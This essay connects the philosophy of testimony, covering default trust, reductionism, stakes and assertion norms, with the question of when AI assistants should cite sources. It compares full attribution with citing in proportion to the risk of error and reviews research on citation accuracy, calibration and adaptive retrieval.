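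A speaker who relied on default trust would give evidence only for claims that hearers have some reason to doubt. The freezing point of water needs no evidence, and neither does the claim that 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, unless the hearer remembers working at the office that day. A speaker's motives can also give hearers a reason to doubt. Plantinga would believe you about your summer vacation but not about a deodorant that a company pays you to advertise, so you would need test results to back your claims about the deodorant. But this rule depends on what hearers happen to doubt, so it wouldn't prompt a speaker to give evidence for a painkiller dose that is wrong but plausible.

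### Whether experience can justify trust in general

David Hume thought that trust needs evidence and that experience supplies it. He wrote in 1748 that people believe witnesses and historians because they are used to finding that testimony matches reality. According to global reductionism, the general reliability of testimony is a reason to believe a particular claim. For example, if a friend says that he got a puppy, a listener can reason that people mostly say true things, so he probably did.

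Critics object that nobody can establish the middle step without going in a circle. If you check Alice's claim by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, you eventually return to Alice or keep asking new people forever. The alternative is to check enough facts yourself, which no one has time to do. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, quotes Coady's complaint that it is absurd to think anyone has done the necessary "field-work". Many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or a fair sample of their country's laws.

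Van Cleve replied that he has checked a great deal. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where someone said it would be. He argued that what matters is the share of his checks that came out well, even if he has checked only a small fraction of his beliefs. A small sample can support a broader conclusion, but only about things that resemble the sample. People who direct a visitor to the restroom usually know the building, so their record is weak evidence about the reliability of people who describe ancient Greece or the effects of rent control. Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey both argue that testimony is too mixed a category for this kind of inference.

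Shogenji defends the global view by turning Coady's point about interpretation around. Coady thinks that learners of a language must presume that people mostly tell the truth. Shogenji replies that they need only treat this as a hypothesis and see whether it works. Suppose a learner guesses that "amer" means bitter, and then hears someone say it while tasting something that the learner also finds bitter. Let I be this interpretation, C the claim that testimony is generally credible, and O the observation. Leaving out background beliefs, the reasoning is:

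P(I and C | O) > P(I and C), because P(O | I and C) > P(O)

A speaker is more likely to say "amer" about a bitter sample if the word means "bitter" and people mostly tell the truth, so hearing the word makes it more probable that both are true. Each such observation adds a little support, and children have made many by the time they can understand testimony, so they already have evidence that testimony is credible. Parents speed this up by naming things in front of their children.

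Later evidence for testimony can be indirect. Seeing snow on the roof of a southbound train supports reports of snow in Maine, even for someone who never goes there. That person may know only from other people that southbound trains usually come from Maine. Shogenji argues that relying on their testimony isn't circular, because the observer is testing the hypothesis that all this testimony is credible, and snow on the roof is much more likely if that hypothesis is true.

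This answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't fully deal with the variety of testimony. A child who learned the word "bitter" has evidence that people describe tastes correctly, but that is only weak evidence that they are right about medicine. So the subject of a claim should affect whether a speaker backs it with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts what friends say about their own taste in music, which is nearly always right, with what they say about politics. A friend doesn't need a source to name a favorite band, but should have one when claiming that rent control reduces the supply of housing.

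### Judging one speaker at a time

Fricker considered the global project hopeless. Under her local reductionism, the hearer needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable about this subject on this occasion. Suppose a friend has announced new pets before, and each time you went and saw the animal. You then have a reason to believe the next announcement without having to ask a third person about your friend's honesty.

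The standard problem case is a visitor who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The visitor knows almost nothing about the stranger but still seems justified in believing the answer. Reductionists such as Tim Kenyon reply that the visitor has many clues. The stranger may look like a local and answer without hesitation, and people are usually cooperative about giving directions. Bräuer, discussing a man who asks a pedestrian for the time, accepts that such clues are often available but thinks the man could believe her without them. Fricker herself allowed trust to be the default for some subjects, even with strangers. Shogenji finds this position hard to distinguish from non-reductionism.

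Small children are a harder case for reductionists, because a three-year-old has had little chance to check a parent's record. Lackey replies that non-reductionists have a similar problem. They say that a hearer loses the right to believe when there is reason for doubt, but a child too young to weigh reasons for trust is also too young to recognize reasons for doubt. Sanford Goldberg answers that parents can do this for the child, by noticing bad information and shielding the child from it.

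Local reductionism is the most demanding view for speakers, but it requires reasons to trust the speaker, which may differ from evidence for the claim. Someone giving directions to a hotel can supply such a reason by saying "I work there." A cited source is usually more testimony, so the hearer needs reasons to trust it too. A hearer who doubts a pharmacist about the maximum dose of a painkiller can read the package leaflet, but then has to trust whoever wrote it. Citing the leaflet helps if the hearer has better reasons to trust it than to trust the pharmacist. Citing a source the hearer has never heard of helps much less.

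### The anonymous blogger and the alien notebook

Reductionists charge that default trust makes people gullible. Fricker's example is a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Default trust seems to let readers believe the post because they have no particular reason to doubt it. In Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence against the story, but you also have no reason to think that the writing really is English or that the author was serious.

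Some non-reductionists would believe the aliens and consider it a fault to doubt others without cause. Christopher Green argues that eyesight raises the same problem. Suppose someone is suddenly transported to an unfamiliar place and sees objects through what looks like a window but might be a screen showing a magnified picture of a distant scene. If this person can trust their eyes without first ruling out a screen, Green sees no reason to ask more of the notebook's reader. But this person should arguably hesitate too, which makes the comparison less helpful.

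Goldberg and David Henderson had a more useful reply, which keeps default trust but requires hearers to be alert enough to notice any signs of error. Goldberg gives the example of Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone and would believe any speaker, whatever the evidence. He says her belief isn't justified even when a speaker tells her the truth and gives no cause for doubt, because she would have believed a falsehood just as readily. Fricker had called default trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating" and wanted hearers to assess every speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that once non-reductionists also require alertness, the two sides may disagree mostly about what to call the view.

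Watching for unreliable speakers is useful only if people can spot them. In the usual experiment, students watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge each one. Bond and DePaulo reviewed 384 research samples and found success rates within a few points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that this monitoring is unnecessary if the only goal is to form mostly true beliefs. He cites an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which viewers judged more accurately when more of the statements were honest. When 75% were honest, a viewer who believed everything would have been right 75% of the time. Herbert thinks honesty is the norm in ordinary life, because liars face shame, resentment and a loss of standing. If so, someone who believed everything they were told would still be right most of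 the time.

Herbert's argument rests on speakers being honest, but honest speakers can be mistaken. He also acknowledges that the experiments mainly tested whether people can read signs such as fidgeting and tone of voice, not whether they notice when a claim conflicts with something they already know. Speakers can make such conflicts easier to notice by adding details, such as a date or a source, that hearers can compare with other information. A confident tone is a poor substitute for these details because hearers are bad at judging speakers by their manner.

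### When the stakes are high

Being wrong one time in ten is tolerable for directions to a restroom but alarming for the dose of a painkiller. Reductionism and non-reductionism, as usually stated, apply the same rule to both. Some philosophers have proposed hybrid views that vary what a hearer needs. Fricker has suggested that adults need positive reasons but small children don't. Lackey argues that the speaker must actually be reliable, while the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational. On her view, the notebook's reader has too little reason to believe it, but the visitor looking for a hotel probably has enough.

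Bräuer thinks a hearer's right to believe a speaker depends on practical risk. A man who asks a pedestrian for the time on his way to meet friends for a beer can simply believe the answer. A surgeon, Nadja, asks a colleague which procedure is best for a patient with a severe heart defect. The patient is in no immediate danger, so she has time to check. If the operation failed, "I had no reason not to believe him" would be a terrible explanation at a malpractice trial. In a third case, adapted from Stewart Cohen, two travelers have an important meeting at the Chicago airport. A man sitting nearby says their flight stops there, and they sensibly decide to check with the airport agent.

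To explain the difference, Bräuer draws on Edward Craig's theory that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. In a small group, speakers know what each hearer needs and can adjust what they say. In a large society they often don't, so people develop a general standard for assertion that is high enough for most purposes. If the standard were too high, people would hardly ever tell each other anything. Hearers can usually assume that a speaker meets this standard, so they have a presumptive right to believe the speaker. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the ordinary standard may be too low and the right lapses.

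The hearer then needs a reason to think that the speaker is especially well placed to answer. For example, the speaker may be an expert, like the airport agent, or may know how much depends on the answer and so ought to apply a stricter standard. If Nadja tells her colleague that the operation is a matter of life and death and he still answers without qualification, she has a reason to believe him.

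One might object that high stakes change what people should do but not what they should believe. Perhaps the travelers can believe the man but should check before acting on what he said. Bräuer replies that people judge actions partly by the beliefs behind them, as the court would in Nadja's case. On both accounts, a hearer facing high stakes needs more than the speaker's word before acting, so it makes little difference to the speaker which is right.

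Like the Canadian courts' stricter test near the deciding issue, this view implies that speakers should consider what the hearer will do with the answer. Bräuer's rule for hearers applies only when they have reason to think the risk is high, so someone who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous is still entitled to believe what they are told. A pharmacist who knows the danger can supply the evidence without waiting for the hearer to want it.

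### Giving reasons when someone asks

A speaker who asserts a claim without evidence may still have to give reasons for it later. Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. A speaker who asserts a claim becomes committed to it, and the others treat the speaker as entitled to it by default. They can repeat it and refer anyone who doubts it back to the speaker. In return, the speaker must justify the claim if someone appropriately challenges it. The speaker can give another claim from which the first follows, as in "It was a Saturday, because the following Monday was the third," or defer to another source that made the claim, as in "The calendar says so." A citation is a justification of the second kind.

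Michael Williams uses a similar default-and-challenge model to answer skeptics, who demand a reason for every belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. He denies that every belief needs justifying from the start. As Janvid (2010) explains, some beliefs have a default status in certain situations, where the burden of proof falls on the challenger. These beliefs aren't certain and can lose that status. *Unterwegs zu einer Erkenntnistheorie nach dem Skeptizismus*, a German text from 2003, explains that Williams separates two meanings of "justified". One is that a person formed a belief carefully and responsibly, and the other is that the belief has adequate grounds. Someone who takes the name of an agency's head from last year's directory might be careful enough by ordinary standards but still have poor grounds.

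A speaker has to give reasons only when someone raises a relevant doubt. "Didn't she resign in March?" is a good challenge to a claim about who heads the agency, but repeatedly asking "why?" usually isn't. Speakers following this model would have reasons ready for every claim but state them only when asked. This saves a lot of effort when colleagues know the subject and can interrupt each other. It works badly in a printed book, because readers can't question the author, and with hearers who know too little to raise a relevant doubt. A speaker in that position has to anticipate what a better-informed hearer would ask.

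On the assurance view, a speaker's promise-like guarantee is part of what justifies the hearer's belief. When a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she is inviting you to trust her and taking responsibility for the claim. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words, and knows just as much about your friend, has equally good reason to believe them. The guarantee seems to add nothing to the evidence, though it may explain why you, but not the eavesdropper, could complain to your friend if the shop were closed.

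### What a speaker needs before asserting

Philosophers also disagree about when a speaker may assert something. The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, permits you to assert a claim only if you know it. Its main rival, the evidence norm, requires strong evidence that the claim is true. The two differ when good evidence points to a falsehood. Suppose a caller asks who heads an agency, and a receptionist gives the name on the agency's website, unaware that this person resigned an hour ago. The answer satisfies the evidence norm but violates the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false. Even so, few people would blame the receptionist.

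Lackey, who defends a version of the evidence norm, uses the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches biology. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it. Since knowing something requires believing it, she doesn't know it either. Lackey still thinks that Stella's assertion is proper and that her students can learn from it. Robert Audi doubts that they gain knowledge by taking the word of someone who will deceive them to keep her job. One could also reply that the school board is the real speaker and Stella only passes on its message. The case would be much less puzzling if she said, "The textbook says that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*."

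A norm helps hearers only if speakers mostly follow it. Mona Simion argues that speakers follow the knowledge norm because doing so earns them a good reputation and makes others more willing to help them. Bräuer compares assertion to traffic, where drivers assume that others will keep to the correct side of the road. Fricker objected that drivers have a selfish reason to obey the rules, while speakers often benefit from lying. Bräuer answers that someone asking a pedestrian for the time would be paranoid to worry about this, and that a hearer needs further reasons to believe a speaker only when the hearer sees concrete signs of a motive to deceive.

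Neither norm requires speakers to state their evidence, but both affect which claims they should support with it, because naming a source can change the claim. If the receptionist says, "The website listed her as head this morning," the statement is true, the receptionist knows it, and the caller learns how recent the information is. Similarly, someone who has read one study of rent control can report what it found without being in a position to assert that rent control reduces the supply of housing. A speaker with neither knowledge nor a decent source can say "as far as I know" or send the hearer to someone better informed.

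These norms also cover plausible errors that listeners who trust by default would miss. A pharmacist who only half remembers a dose shouldn't assert it, even if the customer would believe it without question. But speakers can apply these norms only as well as they can judge their own knowledge, and a pharmacist who feels certain of the wrong dose will see no need to check the leaflet.

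## A source for every checkable claim

An AI assistant that chooses which of its claims need a source can be overconfident, like the pharmacist, and leave out a source that was needed. The simplest remedy is to cite a source for every claim a reader could check, even the freezing point of water.

The argument for citing every checkable claim is that readers can't tell from the prose which claims a language model was unsure of, since it writes a wrong drug dose as fluently as a right one. If the assistant cites only the claims it treats as doubtful, the reader can't tell whether an uncited claim is common knowledge or a confident error. If it must cite every checkable claim, any reader can see that a missing citation is a fault.

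The model is also badly placed to judge which claims need no source. The same parameters produce both the false claim and the judgment that it is too obvious to need a source, so the errors left unsourced will tend to be the confident ones. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that language models keep no record linking the text they write to the documents behind it, so the model can't go back to see where a claim came from.

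### From a test of support to a rule for every sentence

The view grew out of a test with a narrower purpose. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, wanted a uniform way to judge whether generated text sticks to its sources. They called a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source with it and an ordinary hearer would affirm this sentence:

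According to P, s

Here P is the source, or the relevant part of it, and s is the statement, interpreted as of a particular time. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released the album *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a hearer would agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" doesn't identify "he", so the judge can't test it on its own and has to read it as the full sentence it stands for in the conversation.

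The test doesn't cover whether the source is right or reputable, which Rashkin and colleagues left to other measures. When they tried it on small models trained to answer questions in conversation, about 87% of the intelligible answers passed if the model had the relevant document, and 22% to 25% if it didn't. Requiring full attribution holds a machine to a standard that people rarely meet in ordinary conversation. In another dataset, of chats about Wikipedia topics, only 15.6% of the human-written replies passed, probably because people add opinions and things they already know.

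Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) argued in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that systems should aim to give a source for every generated statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because the system may be wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. The main exceptions were statements about the system itself and questions to the user. They took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, but their rule is stricter than Wikipedia's, which lets editors leave out a citation when nobody is likely to object.

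Liu and colleagues then had people apply this standard to four search assistants of early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Across 1,450 questions, citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 68.7% for Perplexity to 11.1% for YouChat, though all these figures are now out of date.

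Their other main finding has held up better. Across the four systems, those with more accurate citations seemed less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. Four systems are weak evidence, but the likely reason is that the easiest way to support every sentence is to repeat what web pages say, which may not answer the question. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave an accurately cited but irrelevant answer, copying sentences about biological evolution from its sources.

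### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

To cite while writing, a system first retrieves passages and numbers them. It then prompts the model to answer only from these passages and to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. The model generates these numbers along with the text, so each number depends on what the model has written so far.

To cite afterwards, the model writes an answer without citations, then software splits it into sentences and searches for evidence for each one, matching either words or meaning. The version used for comparison in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also splits the documents into sentences so that it can point to a particular one. In some systems, a model then picks the search results that actually support the sentence. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing during writing is efficient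 but relies on the model to follow the citation format, while citing afterwards works with models not trained to cite but takes more computation.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table gives its results on FEVER, a collection of short claims to verify, and ALCE, a set of open questions. Precision is the share of the system's citations that were correct, and coverage is the share of the expected citations that appeared in the answer. The advanced methods add further steps, such as written-out reasoning or repeated checking.

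| Dataset and method | While writing: precision | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: precision | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, simple retrieval | 78% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| FEVER, advanced method | 100% | 27% | 83% | 74% |
| ALCE, simple retrieval | 42% | 34% | 44% | 62% |
| ALCE, advanced method | 24% | 37% | 63% | 75% |

On the FEVER dataset, citing while writing gave fewer but more accurate citations than citing afterwards. This tradeoff was large only for the advanced methods, and on ALCE, citing afterwards gave citations that were both more numerous and more accurate. Two librarians checked samples from all the datasets and found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards when the stakes are high and citing while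 writing when precision matters most.

One of their results should be treated with caution. On ALCE, adding citations after writing the answer scored 88% on a combined measure of correctness without retrieval, but only 34% with it. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that retrieval does the most to improve citations, and it may reflect how they adapted the dataset more than how well either method works.

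A rule that every claim needs a source prioritizes coverage, which favors adding citations after the text is written. The drawback is that the model then searches only for sources that agree with what it has already written, as in post-rationalization.

A third method is to select the evidence first and write only from that. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, note that this ties the answer strictly to its evidence but takes several calls to the model. They also tested how completely 18 models cite while writing, counting only correct answers. GPT-5.2 always cited the right document when one was enough, but cited only 87% of the necessary documents when the answer depended on a chain of facts. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document dates a coup in Kinshasa to 28 March 2004, and another identifies Kinshasa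 as the capital. If the answer cites only the first document, readers must already know that Kinshasa is the capital to see that the citation supports the answer.

### Why medicine is the best case for the rule

Medicine is unusually well suited to citing a source for every checkable claim, because errors can injure people, clinicians have little time to search, and good sources are already in one place. The tests in *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used 24.6 million documents from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

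In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered yes-or-no biomedical questions and explained its answers. When it retrieved papers and cited them while writing, it answered 93% of the questions correctly, but the citations fully supported only 54% of its statements. When it answered from memory and a system found papers afterwards, support rose to 80% and correct answers fell to 88%. On a second set of questions, correct answers fell much further, from 76% to 51%. In the best method, the model retrieved and cited papers as it wrote, and the system then searched again for each statement. This kept the higher accuracy and raised support to 85%.

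The kind of search also mattered. Searching by exact words worked better overall than searching by meaning, and ranking the exact-word results by meaning worked slightly better still. Searching by meaning can return a near match, which doesn't help check a claim about a particular drug. For a claim that chlorotoxin is a type of peptide, it returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin.

Wang and colleagues also found that better citations can accompany worse answers. A smaller model answered 71% of the questions correctly from memory and 83% with retrieval, yet the citations found afterwards supported 59% of its statements when it answered from memory and 49% when it used retrieval. The researchers explain that a real paper can support a statement that is false or irrelevant to the question. A hospital that chose a system by its citations alone could pick the one that gives more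 wrong answers.

### Too much for the reader

Critics of the rule worry that nobody can use so many citations. Checking references is hard even for many people who do it as part of their work. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of 203 peer reviewers in which 63.1% struggled to find the supporting passage in a cited source and 47.3% said checking took substantial mental effort.

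Showing more evidence on the page doesn't always help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) tested a tool that matched each claim in an answer to claims and evidence in the source papers. The 26 NASA researchers in the study trusted the model less with the tool than with ordinary citations (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they edited its text no more. They also rated the tool less usable, and one called it "cluttered". The software was slow and participants had only about twenty minutes per task, so the ratings might have improved with practice.

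Defenders of full attribution can reply that an assistant may have evidence for every claim without showing it all at once. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that opens in stages. A reader clicks on a sentence to split it into claims, on a claim to see how many excerpts support or contradict it, and on an excerpt to open the source at that passage. Fifteen students used this display and a tool for asking questions about the papers, then rewrote a claim from memory to fit the evidence. An outside judge graded the rewritten claims 4.00 on average with the staged display and 2.87 with the other tool, and the students' effort was similar with both. This answers the complaint about clutter fairly well. But the students had ten minutes to study a single claim, and few people asking an assistant about a painkiller would spend that long.

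### Sentences with nothing to cite

Some sentences in an answer have no source because they make no new claim about the world. They restate the question, lead into the next point or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. The rule can safely exempt restatements and transitions.

Conclusions are harder to source, but the test of support allows inference. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. That source can support the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, provided the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy. The assistant should cite the figures and show the sum.

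Every exemption brings back some of the judgment that the rule was meant to remove. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) have a language model pick out the sentences that need no citation, and discard them before scoring a report. This is less risky than letting the assistant exempt its own claims, since "this sentence only repeats the question" is much easier to verify than "everyone knows this". True claims that no page states are a bigger problem. A strict rule would make the assistant leave them out, or at least say that it found no source.

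### Links that only look like evidence

The most serious objection is that an assistant can obey the rule by attaching any plausible link. The reader is then worse off than with no citation, because the claim looks checked. A model without a source may invent one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of invented academic references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5, also a recent model, was at the high end of the range.

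Requiring exact quotes prevents a model from inventing evidence, but the quotes may still not fully support its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told fourteen models to attach a word-for-word quote from a clinical guideline to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the quote supported only the aspirin and the dose, not the starting week. Most of the missing evidence was in the passages the model had read. When another model searched those passages again, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

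The remedy is to check each citation before the reader sees it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarizing system in which every sentence must end with a citation marker. The software tests whether the cited text supports the whole sentence, then breaks the sentence into single facts and tests each one, a check that could catch the unsupported week. If a sentence fails, the software tries to repair it and deletes it if the repair doesn't work, but a sentence that passes can still be false.

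Long reports need such checks at every stage, because citations get lost when several copies of a model pass notes to one another. In one leading open system, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the model that assembled the text. About 31% of that model's errors were claims its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the model to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by 5%.

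The rule protects readers against unsupported claims when it is combined with checks like these. Otherwise, an assistant that cites a source for every claim may mislead readers more than one that cites none.

### The five claims under this rule

Full attribution requires a source for all five claims from the start. For the freezing point of water, the assistant would link to a physics reference that hardly anyone will open. For the weekday of 1 January 2000, it would link to a calendar, which would also let readers catch the error if the model had written "Sunday". Both links are worth the small extra effort because readers don't have to trust the model's judgment of what is obvious, though the effort adds up over millions of answers.

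The rule is most useful for the painkiller. The assistant should quote the maximum dose from the leaflet and whom it applies to, since a quote that gives the dose without the age group could still lead to an overdose. For the head of the agency, it should link to an official page and give the page's date, because an outdated page can still pass the test of support.

The standard is weak on disputed questions such as the effects of rent control. An assistant could accurately cite one study to claim that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, or a different study to claim the opposite, without mentioning that economists disagree.

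## Evidence in proportion to the risk of error

One approach is for an assistant to back a claim with evidence only when the claim is likely enough to be wrong, given how much harm an error would do. If it had to cite a source for every checkable claim, it would put as much work into the freezing point of water as into the dose of a painkiller.

US courts often reason about accidents this way. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while the man who looked after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner must take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury that would follow. For an assistant, the precaution is to find evidence and show it.

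### Deriving the threshold

Four quantities go into the decision:

- p is the error risk, the probability that the claim is false.
- L is the loss if someone relies on the claim and it is wrong.
- d is the chance that seeking and showing evidence catches the error before it does harm.
- c is the cost of the evidence, including the search fee, the wait and the clutter on the page.

With a bare assertion, the expected loss is p × L. With evidence, the cost c is certain, and an error still gets through with probability 1 − d. Evidence is therefore the better choice when

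p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves p × d × L > c. The error risk above which evidence pays is

p* = c / (d × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 and d is 0.5. If an error would cause a loss of 20, the threshold is 10%. If it would cause a loss of 100, as a wrong dose might, the threshold is 2%. If it would cause a loss of only 1, the threshold is 200%, which no probability can reach, so evidence for the claim is never worth giving.

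The search fee is usually the smallest part of c. If a search costs one cent, d is still 0.5, and a mistake costs the reader a dollar, the threshold is 2%. Adding ten cents to c for the reader's wait and the extra link raises the threshold to 22%. Nobody has a good figure for what a reader's attention is worth, so the formula is more useful for comparing claims than for setting an exact cutoff.

The value of d depends heavily on when the assistant looks for evidence. If it searches first and writes from what it finds, the search can correct a wrong dose even if the reader never opens the link. If it adds the citation afterwards, only a reader who checks the page can catch the mistake, and when nobody checks, d is close to zero. At d = 0.01, even a loss of 100 gives a threshold of 100%, so an unchecked citation added afterwards isn't worth including for any claim the model might be right about.

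The formula leaves out some benefits of evidence. A source can persuade a reader to accept a true claim that sounds wrong, and it can credit a researcher for an idea. But the formula handles stakes well. L is much larger for the user with a feverish relative than for the quiz player, so the threshold is lower for that user, in line with the Canadian courts and Bräuer.

### Estimating the error risk

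To use the formula, an assistant needs to estimate p for each claim. Researchers usually judge such estimates by their calibration. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. If only 70% of them are true, the gap is 20 percentage points. Researchers commonly group answers by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

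One estimate of the risk of error comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or word-piece) before it writes one. If "Saturday" gets 97% after "1 January 2000 was a", one can read the risk of error as 3%. This works less well for longer claims, because the model assigns probabilities to specific wordings. "She resigned in March" and "she stepped down in March" make the same claim, but the probability is split between them.

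Training a model to be an assistant can also distort these numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points when the model had only learned to predict text, and 7.4 points after further training made it an assistant.

Agreement across samples is another way to estimate the risk of error. Software asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer seems confident on its own, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

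Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They group answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

If all ten answers are "Saturday", the entropy is zero. If five are "Saturday" and five are "Sunday", it is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Grouping answers by meaning prevents different wordings from counting as different answers, but the method catches only errors that vary between samples. If the training text repeated the same mistake many times, all ten answers will contain it. Extra samples also cost money and take time, so for a simple question the assistant might do just as well to search.

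The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. More reasoning made them more overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 tests. Both papers can be right about the overall level of overconfidence, since a reasoning model can be less overconfident than a similar model that answers directly and still be overconfident. But they disagree about whether longer reasoning helps, and the answer may depend on the task.

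Models are worst calibrated on difficult questions. Leading models of early 2025 failed most of the expert questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. These results overstate the everyday problem, because the exam excludes questions that models could already answer.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and subtracted the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. This training greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas rewarding correct answers alone had made calibration worse.

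Good calibration may not be enough for this rule, because the assistant also needs estimates that separate its true claims from its false ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90% sure" to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose which claims to back. The estimates must also be accurate at the confident end of the scale, where a 2% threshold lies. Distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 4% takes several hundred claims of the same kind. Current estimates may be good enough for a 10% threshold on ordinary facts, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a dose needs a source.

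### Early systems that retrieved only when unsure

Well before assistants routinely searched the web, researchers were using estimates like these to decide when to retrieve documents, an approach they called adaptive retrieval. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) estimated the risk of error from how obscure a question's subject was. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions, such as who directed a film or where someone was born, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

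Models answered questions about popular subjects well from memory but did badly on rare ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular subjects. Retrieval helped a great deal with rare subjects, but for popular ones a poor passage could lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would have been right from memory. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve only when a subject's page views fell below a cutoff, which they set separately for each kind of question. This improved results by up to 10% and cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half.

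The finding about popular subjects exposes a gap in the formula. Suppose that looking for evidence turns a correct claim into a wrong one with probability f. Evidence then pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

and the threshold becomes (c + fL) / ((d + f)L). With c = 1, d = 0.5 and L = 100, a value of f of just 1% nearly doubles the threshold, from 2% to 3.9%. Searching an unreliable web for something the model already knows can do more harm than good, especially when the stakes are high.

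*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, a system that decided sentence by sentence whether to retrieve evidence. The model drafted its next sentence. If any token in the draft had a probability below a set level, the software used the draft as a search query, and the model rewrote the sentence using the retrieved passages. In a biography, for example, the model could write the opening line from memory but use a retrieved source for the subject's university degree.

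*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to produce special markers that indicated whether to retrieve, whether a passage was relevant and whether it supported what the model had written. Developers could make retrieval more or less frequent by changing how probable the retrieval marker had to be, much like moving p*. The training labels ultimately came from GPT-4, so the smaller model learned which sentences GPT-4 labeled as worth looking up, and those may not be the ones the smaller model gets wrong.

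### Errors that the model is sure about

All these systems handle confident mistakes poorly. Suppose a model gives evidence only when it estimates the risk of error to be above 2%. If the true risk that a dose is wrong is 5% but the model estimates 0.5%, it will state the dose without evidence. Requiring a source for every claim is meant to expose such mistakes.

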